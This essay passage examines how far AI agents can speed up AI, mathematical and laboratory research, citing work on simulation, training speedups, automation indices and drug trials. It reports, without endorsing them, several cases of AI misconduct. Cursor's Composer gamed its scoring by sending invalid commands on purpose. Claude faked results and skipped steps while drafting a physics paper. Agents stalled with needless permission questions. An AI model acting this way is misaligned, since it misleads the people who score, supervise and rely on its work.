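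Simulation removes most of the wait, as game-playing systems show. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Training updated its weights about 700,000 times in that period, or more than 20 times a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many games. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. More complicated games took longer. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained for ten months, playing the equivalent of 45,000 years, before it beat the world champions in 2019.

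These systems could learn so quickly because a computer can simulate chess exactly. The rules are complete, and the computer can determine who won. A simulation of baking bread, by contrast, is only as accurate as its programmers' knowledge of dough.

Programming is harder to simulate than chess but easier than baking bread. Developers train agents in copies of real programming environments, but Jackson and colleagues find the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. A simulated user may accept code that a real user would reject.

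### The "Goodhart Singularity"

If the simulation lacks other people, an AI company cannot make up for that with more computers. Reed (2026) uses this point in *The Goodhart Singularity* to argue against the idea that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would soon be better than people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated system to keep improving on its tests while falling short at the work the tests represent.

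Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they get to practise. Reed's example is Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where an engineer may spend a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness in a leading model. Reed asks why this piecemeal work would become unnecessary once AI systems do the research.

For most jobs, AI companies have few examples of the work to train models on. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but has few records of each step somebody took and how it turned out. Code is an exception, because programmers have published the work itself. Reed compares training on advice about other jobs to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. Even a model that needed a thousand times fewer examples would not solve this, because it can't learn from examples that don't exist.

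Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. First, AI researchers in a data centre would struggle to judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. Second, the success of a product or a negotiating position depends on preferences that people reveal only when they have to choose, so the information doesn't exist until then. Reed likes to spend weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, but finds the plan worthless about five minutes after the other players start making moves.

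If this is right, AI systems will have to learn most jobs by doing them for real customers, at the pace of real business. As an example of what happens otherwise, Reed cites SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix bugs in real software. The people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept.

One objection is that the isolated system could invent a much better way of learning, then learn everything else very quickly once released. Reed answers that nobody can tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to try it on. This is the weakest part of the argument, because developers can collect many kinds of problem and hold some back to test whether a method works on unfamiliar ones. The nine families of tasks that Qin and colleagues used are a small start. But a computer could score all of them and none took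 longer than an hour, so a method that did well on them might still fail at negotiation.

Cursor's experience partly supports Reed. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get something done are less forgiving.

But Composer also learned to cheat with real users. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer sent an invalid command, so when Composer was likely to fail, it learned to send an invalid command on purpose to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask users questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed this only because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they changed the scoring. Real use provides better evidence than a test, but somebody still has to turn that evidence into a score, and a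 model can exploit that score like any other.

Reed's data centre is also more isolated than any leading AI company. Tab alone gets 400 million requests a day, and developers already train on some of what users do. For these companies, the practical limit is how long it takes to find out whether each kind of work succeeded. A user rejects a bad line of code in a second, but may need a year to learn that a business plan was bad.

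### Where a computer can check the answer

The argument doesn't hold for correctness in mathematics. Claude proved its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis without customers to learn from. Mathematicians read and condensed the proof, Lean checked it, and an independent proof later reached the same result by a different method, as Gusev and Bernal Neira report. A system could practise on such problems in complete isolation and still find out each time whether its proof is valid.

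Reed attributes AI's success in programming to the fact that code is text, which AI systems learn from. Being able to check the result probably matters at least as much. A contract is also text, but a lawyer may not find out whether a clause works until a dispute reaches court years later, so a lawyer's AI agent can write a thousand contracts in one night and learn very little from them.

A proof checker does not measure whether a theorem is worth proving. On 11 September 2026, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies' push to use mathematical problems as a benchmark harms the subject. Their complaint is close to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. Solving a famous problem used to be a sign that someone had understood something new, but a company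 that aims only at the solution may find it without that understanding.

Programs are harder to check than proofs. Fast tests can show whether code runs, but not whether another programmer will understand it in two years.

Mathematics and much of programming could therefore race ahead of management or teaching, even if the same model does all of them.

### What people learn, and how long it lasts

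People need far fewer examples to learn than AI systems. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many words. The comparison is a little unfair, since the child also sees, touches and asks questions, while the model learns about far more subjects than any child. But a chess grandmaster also needs only a tiny fraction of the 44 million games AlphaZero trained on.

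People can't copy what they have learned directly to others. When Cursor updates Composer, every user has the improved version the next time they open it. A master baker has to train each apprentice separately, and most of what the baker knows about the feel of dough will be lost when the baker dies. But copying spreads a wrong lesson to everyone just as quickly, whereas bakers who learn separately are unlikely to all start making the same mistake at once.

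Training a person also takes much longer than replacing a model. OpenAI's last three flagship models came out about 65 days apart on average. At that rate, OpenAI would release 22 new flagships during a four-year degree. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release, so a four-year degree designed around GPT-5 would lose the model before its first students graduated.

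Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that by the time a new curriculum built for today's models takes effect, newer models will have replaced them. They advise universities to plan for capabilities that keep growing and to decide in advance how they will respond when agents outperform people in a field. A course on how to tell a sound experiment from a weak one should stay useful much longer than a course on how to write instructions for one particular model, which will soon be outdated. That may change if agents become better judges of experiments than people.

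Reed's point about practice applies to people as well. Young programmers and lawyers have traditionally learned by doing the simpler work, which agents take over first. A firm that gives all of this work to agents saves money this year, but in ten years it may have nobody who can judge the agents' harder work.

Agents could also speed up human training by shortening the wait for feedback. A student who gets comments on an essay after a minute, instead of two weeks, can rewrite it the same evening. That allows more attempts in a term, provided the comments are right and the student does the rewriting. Agents would do little to speed up training for a negotiator or a new head teacher, who must wait as long as any agent to see how a decision turns out.

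## Waiting for computer experiments

An agent that tries to improve AI models can write an experiment, run it and read the result on the same group of computers, without waiting for a physical process or having to win over customers. If agents can't greatly speed up this kind of research, they will probably struggle to speed up research that requires experiments on cells or people. But computer experiments take time too, because most experiments in AI research involve training a model, which can take from minutes to months.

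### One experiment from idea to result

In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a typical problem about optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of training text. Muon, a recent optimizer, needs only half as much extra memory as AdamW, the usual choice. The agent had to find out whether using the spare memory could improve Muon, and it tested its ideas by training a small language model with 124 million weights.

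In one experiment, the agent added weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights from growing too large. To test a change like this, it has to plan the change, write the code, wait for a free chip, train the model, compare the result with the unchanged version and choose what to try next. The times in the table are invented, though these agents do typically write the code in less than a minute.

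| Step | Researcher | Agent | Does faster thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and plan a change | 2 hours | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Write the code | 5 hours | 1 minute | Yes |
| Wait for a free chip | 1 hour | 1 hour | No |
| Train the model | 3 hours | 3 hours | No |
| Analyse the result and pick the next idea | 2 hours | 4 minutes | Yes |
| Total | 13 hours | 4 hours 10 minutes | |

The agent finishes this cycle about three times as fast as the researcher and spends 96% of that time waiting. If the training run took two weeks instead of three hours, the agent would still save nearly nine hours, but its cycle would be less than 3% shorter than the researcher's.

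The real session ran for over twenty hours without human intervention, and the agent spent most of that time waiting for training runs to finish. A screenshot of an agent running in the same framework shows a counter at 39,300 tokens after 8 hours and 39 minutes. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes that much in 13 minutes. If the counter includes everything the agent wrote, writing instantly would have saved only those 13 minutes.

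The agent made good use of the wait by training several models at once, one on each chip. It documented more than 40 experiments. If it ran six at a time, as the agent in the screenshot did, 40 experiments would take about seven rounds of three hours each. The last experiment could then build on a chain of at most six earlier results. With 40 chips, the agent could have finished in three hours, but it would have had to think of all 40 experiments before seeing any results.

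The agent's best version of Muon improved perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by about 5% over the original. Roughly 3% came from a change to how Muon scales its updates and 2% from weight decay. The agent could separate the two effects because it had instructions to change only one thing per experiment. Zimmer and colleagues found that without this rule, agents tended to add a new idea to the last successful one, so nobody could tell which had helped. Testing changes one at a time may therefore take more rounds of experiments.

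Agents also wasted time for reasons unrelated to chips. They stopped to ask whether to continue when the plan already listed further experiments, and they rejected ideas because the code would "take too long to implement". They seem to have learned their estimates of programming time from people.

### Making the training run shorter

An agent can also shorten the wait by rewriting the training code to run faster. Anthropic tests this with every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

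Anthropic warns against taking the 52-fold speedup to mean that a real 90-day training run could finish in less than two days, because the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative than the 52-fold figure. It shows that Claude became far better within a year at a task where it can time every attempt and try again immediately.

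Companies have already tuned the code for their most expensive runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with eight co-authors, points out that a program running at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun fit this. Volunteers had already tuned the code, and the best agent made it only about 1.5% faster.

Agents may also improve one part of the training and leave another as it was. Cunningham and his co-authors describe this case with a formula:

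1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If training consists of two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing at first, and agents make the second part 52 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.96 times as efficient. Even if the second part needed no computing, the overall gain could not exceed a factor of two. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until agents also learned to improve the first part.

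Agents can sometimes save more time by fixing runs that have stopped. At Anthropic, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days of work. Faster thinking directly shortens this kind of delay, because the jobs can't run until somebody finds the fault.

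### Choosing what to run

When a run takes weeks, choosing the wrong experiment wastes a lot of time. Anthropic has also tried letting agents make this choice. In a project it published in April 2026, Claude-based agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured progress on a scale from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

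Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents came up with their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

The agents' 800 hours are cumulative, so ten agents working in parallel would need 80 hours of calendar time, or a little over three days. Two people work about 80 hours between them in a normal week. On these rough numbers, the agents closed about four times as much of the gap with ten times as many hours. They seem to have done better because there were more of them, not because they achieved more per hour. However, the last part of a gap is often the hardest to close, and two people could not have worked 800 hours that week.

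Humans also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which gave the agents a clear number to improve. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. Someone would still have to find out why by running slower and more expensive experiments.

Anthropic also tested Claude on smaller choices within a project, using 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude saw only the work up to that point and had to say what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose idea was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about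 20% of the time.

An agent with this record could give a useful second opinion before a run that needs a lot of compute. It would be less useful as a replacement for a good researcher, because it would overrule many good decisions along with the bad ones.

### Can more thinking replace chips?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. It identifies two major obstacles to a rapid acceleration. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent an acceleration, because better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments and training runs need.

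By its estimate, the amount of computing it takes to train a language model to a given level halves about every six months. If automated researchers sped this up tenfold, the amount would halve every 18 days, or five times during a 90-day training run. A company that waited until the end of those 90 days could train an equally good model in under three days on the same chips. Nobody would therefore start a 90-day run, and researchers would learn from a series of short ones instead.

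The example assumes that researchers can keep finding improvements at this pace with the experiments they can run. A better method also won't shorten the next training run if the company uses it to train a more capable model in the same amount of time.

Others think researchers learn little from experiments unless the models are nearly as large as the best ones. Greenblatt met the same objection when he described his imaginary companies. Both successful agent projects give this view some support. Anthropic's result transferred poorly to larger models, and Zimmer and colleagues say nobody can draw firm conclusions about their improved optimizer without testing it on models of other sizes.

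There is also some evidence from the history of the field. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that better algorithms for pretraining, the main stage of training on text, raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates what this could mean with a deliberately extreme formula:

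C = min(A, T) × T

C stands for capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to stop helping so abruptly, but if they behave even partly like this, a company can't rely on better algorithms alone.

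The number of large experiments that can be run may be shrinking. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold. If both trends continue, a fixed share of the world's chips can run between a sixth and a third fewer experiments of the largest size each year than the year before. A company can offset this by buying a bigger share, but companies can't all do so at once.

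### What the estimates measure

The dispute depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily more research labour makes up for fewer chips, just as it measured how easily more mixing makes up for less baking in the bakery example. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how AI companies divided their spending between researchers and chips as the relative prices changed. If chips become cheaper and a company spends a larger share of its budget on them, it is probably using them in place of people. If their share falls, it probably needs the two together.

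Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they treated all research compute alike, labour and compute could replace each other fairly easily. When they accounted for growth in the best models, and so in the most informative experiments, neither could make up for a shortage of the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both of them helped write, describes the findings as inconclusive. The answer depends on whether researchers need larger experiments as models grow, which the estimate could not settle.

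In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, and only 10% went to final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. These figures show that researchers will use a lot of compute when they have it, but not how they would manage with less.

A third approach uses budgets. If a company spends its money sensibly, an input's share of the budget is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. A 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. If that share also held for research as a whole and never changed, ten times as much research labour with the same chips would multiply total research effort by about 2.2, and a hundred times as much would multiply it by about 4.6. If labour can't easily replace chips, the gains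 would level off much sooner.

A company could get a more direct answer by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra chips to others, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest this but note that it would be expensive. Varying the number of agents instead of people would cost less, as would asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

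Agents also need chips to think, so more thinking can leave fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Thirty thousand agents

Staff at AI companies already report large gains in their own work. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the true gain.

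In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates work from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no person involved. At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at this level, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where Claude at least does large parts of the work under close direction, and none was at level 5.

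IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic calculated this. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation, so the ratings could reflect Claude's blind spots. They also measure who does the work, not how long it takes. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the calendar time and now took none, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

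Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents do research and engineering on Anthropic's systems at any one time. If 30,000 agents worked around the clock, they would put in 720,000 hours a day, or 90,000 eight-hour workdays.

Anthropic's overall progress has not sped up nearly that much. The company checks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI and has not found one, though such a change would be hard to detect early. Anthropic has estimated the trend in its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, up to Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the trend changed with Opus 4.5, scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before. If it changed with Opus 4.6, they have risen 4.3 times as fast, but that model came only two months before Mythos Preview, so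 the higher figure depends almost entirely on one big jump. Even a lasting speedup would not prove that AI was the cause, since more chips or a good idea from a person could have the same effect.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the usual benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking other signs, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, including chips, rather than to people. This share could show that a company is relying more on agents even if its staff misjudge how much the agents help.

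Such misjudgements are likely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, warns that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also criticises the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI systems automate all of it. The absence of work at level 5 is therefore little reassurance, since a company whose staff still supervise everything could already be doing research much faster.

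### How strong is the feedback?

Even a modest speed-up could grow if each improved model helped researchers build the next one sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out how strong this feedback has to be. It asks when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, and gives this condition:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows, e is how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort, and c is how many points the index rises when algorithms improve. Research effort includes human researchers, agents and compute for experiments.

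Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper puts r at about 1. This means research effort has had to triple for efficiency to triple. The paper estimates c at about 6.5 from how scores rise with training compute, so a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points. The feedback can sustain itself only if those seven points are enough to triple research effort again with no new staff or chips, which requires each point to raise research effort by at least 15%.

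Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on these assumptions it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15% over Opus 4.7. Nobody has measured whether it did, so Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the gain per point over a longer period, from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at the start of that period and a fourfold advantage by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. That is a gain of about 9% a point, since the sixteenth root of four is about 1.09. To reach 15% a point, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive over the same period.

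With a gain of 9% a point, the feedback has a strength of about 0.6. A 10% improvement in efficiency would help produce roughly another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, until the total approached 25%. AI would still speed up progress considerably, but progress would slow if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

The true figure for the period could easily be lower than 9%. Staff probably overestimated their gains, and research effort rises by a smaller percentage than engineers' speed, because research also needs compute. But the figure is an average, and recent points are probably worth more than earlier ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 could hardly write a working program. If the value of a point keeps rising, the feedback could pass the threshold without a sudden breakthrough.

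Forethought was more optimistic about the same feedback, largely because it found that AI software had improved faster than research effort had grown. It measured effort by the number of human researchers, but compute for experiments also grew quickly in those years and must have produced some of the improvement. Counting only people therefore overstates how productive each researcher was and how easily automated researchers could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

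The calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also leaves out the revenue from better models. A company can spend this money on more chips, which eases the shortage that held its researchers back. Deliveries and construction slow this loop, but it could sustain progress when better algorithms alone would not.

In an informal note about the paper, two of its authors, both at METR, write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list shortages that might end it early, including data, experiments and compute, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The 15% and 9% figures are a first attempt at a measurement that AI companies could make much better with their own records.

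### "Lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, accepts that models now help to improve themselves but expects much of the benefit to be lost. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he gives three reasons for predicting that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

The first is that agents improve one number at a time. They can reduce a model's error on a test, but the best researchers make many improvements work together in one model without damaging its other abilities. In post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant, he says more than 90% of the challenge is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, which automatically searched for better model designs, but it never changed how he worked. Today's agents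 can do much more than AutoML could, but Anthropic's two most impressive results, the 52-fold speed-up and the 97%, both came from tasks with a single score.

Lambert thinks the biggest problem is that additional agents help less and less. A researcher with three or four agents gains a lot, some people can use 30 or 40, and very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions. Anthropic's use of 30,000 agents suggests that thinking of enough tasks is less of a limit than Lambert thought, because agents now assign work to other agents. It is less clear how many of the 30,000 are doing something that another hasn't already tried.

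Lambert's third reason is that people will keep control of the largest budgets. A company may let agents spend less than a million dollars a day on small optimisations, but he doubts it will let them run billions of dollars' worth of experiments from start to finish. Teams compete for chips, and managers have to decide which of their projects to back. He considers this a minor source of delay, but thinks better models will never remove it.

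The same year of progress could be called linear or exponential, depending on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index works like a logarithm of training compute, so it rises in a straight line when compute grows exponentially. Lambert's more definite claim is that agents will make AI companies much better at refining current methods but won't produce the next fundamental change, such as models that keep learning while people use them.

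Anthropic answers a similar objection by pointing out that ideas on this scale, such as the transformer, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. Agents could therefore speed up the field a great deal without having any such ideas. But with the largest models, seeing what breaks means waiting for a training run that may take months, and if current methods reach their limits, an agent that is good at refining them may spend those months on the wrong model.

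## Waiting for laboratories and clinical trials

A company can shorten a training run with better code or more chips, but biologists have fewer ways to speed up an experiment. Mice, for example, take the same time to mature however well funded the laboratory is. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman gives the example of a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. By Amdahl's law, doing both faster could shorten the project by at most 5%. Much of the rest goes on growing cells, breeding mice, shipping samples and recruiting patients.

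Research that needs no laboratory can speed up much more. *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) describes how the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to write a theoretical paper in two weeks instead of three to five months. He spent more than 50 hours supervising Claude because it repeatedly faked results and skipped steps.

### Four kinds of delay

Physical delays fall into four kinds, and money helps with some much more than others. The first two durations in the table come from experiments on making proteins, reported in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by Smith, Wong and colleagues. The other two concern idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and come from two accounts by the drug company Insilico Medicine, *AI Meets IPF* and *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

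| Kind of delay | Example | Duration | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process with its own speed | A protein-making reaction | 20 hours | A different process, if one exists |
| Scarce equipment | Plates left in the incubator while a robot laboratory is busy | Up to 10 extra hours | More machines, better scheduling |
| Deliveries, handling and recruitment | Enrolling 71 patients in a trial | 9 months | More suppliers, robots or hospitals |
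| An outcome that takes years to appear | Median survival after diagnosis | 2 to 4 years | An earlier sign that predicts the outcome |

Spending more money most clearly shortens waits for equipment, deliveries and handling. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that claims to get from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and put vets on standby. Software can sometimes shorten the wait for a scarce instrument too. Pattison mentions Harvard researchers who used AI to scan the fine structure of brains seven times as fast.

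The process itself is harder to speed up without changing the experiment. Smith and colleagues left most of their mixtures standing for 20 hours but shook others for six hours, depending on which machine was free. Shaking lets in more oxygen, which affects how much protein forms, so the two methods may favour different recipes. Blekhman notes that some mice bred to study a disease give no meaningful result until they are old. If researchers made the mice age faster, they might no longer be studying the same disease.

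Delays also overlap. If a laboratory orders a chemical on the day it starts breeding mice, getting the chemical a month sooner saves no time, because the mice won't be ready.

### Six rounds in a robot laboratory

Smith and colleagues at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. Researchers use it to quickly make small amounts of antibodies, enzymes and other proteins. Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to its robots in Boston.

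In each round, GPT-5 designed recipes for plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each to show how much results varied by chance. Software rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients and kept the plates at 30°C, usually for 20 hours. Because the test protein is fluorescent, the robots measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 analysed the measurements and designed the next round.

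| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Revised the chemical solutions so that robots could dispense them more precisely |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and bacterial extract; gave GPT-5 the internet, analysis tools and a paper on the best existing recipe |
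| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

The rounds add up to 480 plates and about 28,000 recipes, though OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes for the whole project. All six rounds took six months, including two months for the last three.

Six incubations of 20 hours take five days in total, less than 3% of the six months. Even at 30 hours each, they would take only seven and a half days. Most of the time must have gone on other things, such as passing dozens of plates through the same machines, preparing materials and improving the process between rounds.

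People did much of this work. They prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the robots, and wrote the programs that controlled them. In the first round, copies of the same recipe often gave very different results, so staff diluted some solutions, replaced others that left solid particles, and tested the new versions by hand. They also bought chemicals for GPT-5 to try, but most of the enzymes it suggested weren't for sale. From the fourth round, they retested some of the best recipes by hand in small tubes.

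The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. How much GPT-5 contributed to the improvement is unclear. Results jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got its new tools and the rival recipe, but people had also just improved the DNA and the extract. The study did not compare GPT-5 with human designers or an ordinary search program using the same robots. The gains may also be specific to the test protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, it made only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

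GPT-5 made serious design errors on only two of the 480 plates. On one, it converted units incorrectly, which left each well with nothing but two sugars.

If Ginkgo's laboratory had completed a round every two days, it would have finished in 12 days instead of six months. It would have needed more machines, a large stock of chemicals and staff ready to fix problems at any hour. The reaction is fast enough to allow this pace, so in this kind of research a well-funded laboratory could gain far more speed than Ginkgo's did.

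### Seventeen days at the A-Lab

Berkeley's A-Lab showed in 2023 that robots can run experiments around the clock. It makes inorganic powders with three robotic arms and eight furnaces, and Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* put its capacity at up to 200 samples a day. The lab tries to make compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable. Software chooses a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and X-ray measurements indicate what formed. If the recipe fails, the software tries another. The A-Lab's developers first reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

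Two chemists, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, tried to repeat the analysis and found "systematic errors all the way through", as Palgrave told Chemistry World. One of their main objections was that the A-Lab's calculations ignored disorder. In some crystals the atoms form a regular pattern, but different elements can occupy the same position in it. The calculations assumed perfect order, so a disordered compound that chemists already knew could be mistaken for a new one. Leeman, Liu and colleagues later published the criticisms in a journal paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. Gerbrand Ceder, whose group developed the A-Lab, defended it as a demonstration of what such a laboratory can do, but conceded in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

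According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a correction in 2026 upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The correction also narrowed "new" to mean new to the platform that had made the predictions. The robots had made the compounds in 17 days, but chemists took more than two years to settle what the compounds were.

*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) finds that automated methods like these have not considerably changed the overall rate at which researchers discover and make materials, although AI now predicts far more materials than anyone can make. Published recipes often leave out important details, and sometimes nobody knows them. Many of the predicted materials may not be worth testing. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites an analysis of GNoME, a large set of crystals predicted by AI, which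 found little evidence that the candidates were new, credible and useful all at once.

### Rentosertib, from target to trial

Testing a drug takes longer than testing a powder, because patients have to take it and doctors have to observe the effects. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on) for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Software combined data from patients' tissue with scientific publications and ranked an enzyme called TNIK as the top target. A second program generated molecules that might block TNIK. Chemists made the most promising ones, but the early versions dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so the chemists had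 to improve them before further tests.

The dates in the table come from Ren and colleagues and from three accounts by Insilico Medicine: *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022), *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and an announcement (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Software identifies TNIK as a target |
| February 2021 | Insilico announces a drug candidate, after about 18 months of work |
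| November 2021 | First human doses, in eight healthy volunteers |
| February 2022 | Start of phase 1, which tests safety in 78 healthy volunteers |
| April or June 2023 (Insilico gives both) | Phase 2a starts enrolling patients |
| August 2024 | The last of 71 patients finishes phase 2a |
| September 2026 | First patient in phase 3 |
| 2029 or 2030 | Approval, if all goes well |

In phase 2a, 22 centres in China randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, without telling patients or doctors who got which. The trial mainly tested safety. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), published by the lead hospital, PUMCH, reports that the most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, and that all side effects went away when patients stopped taking the drug.

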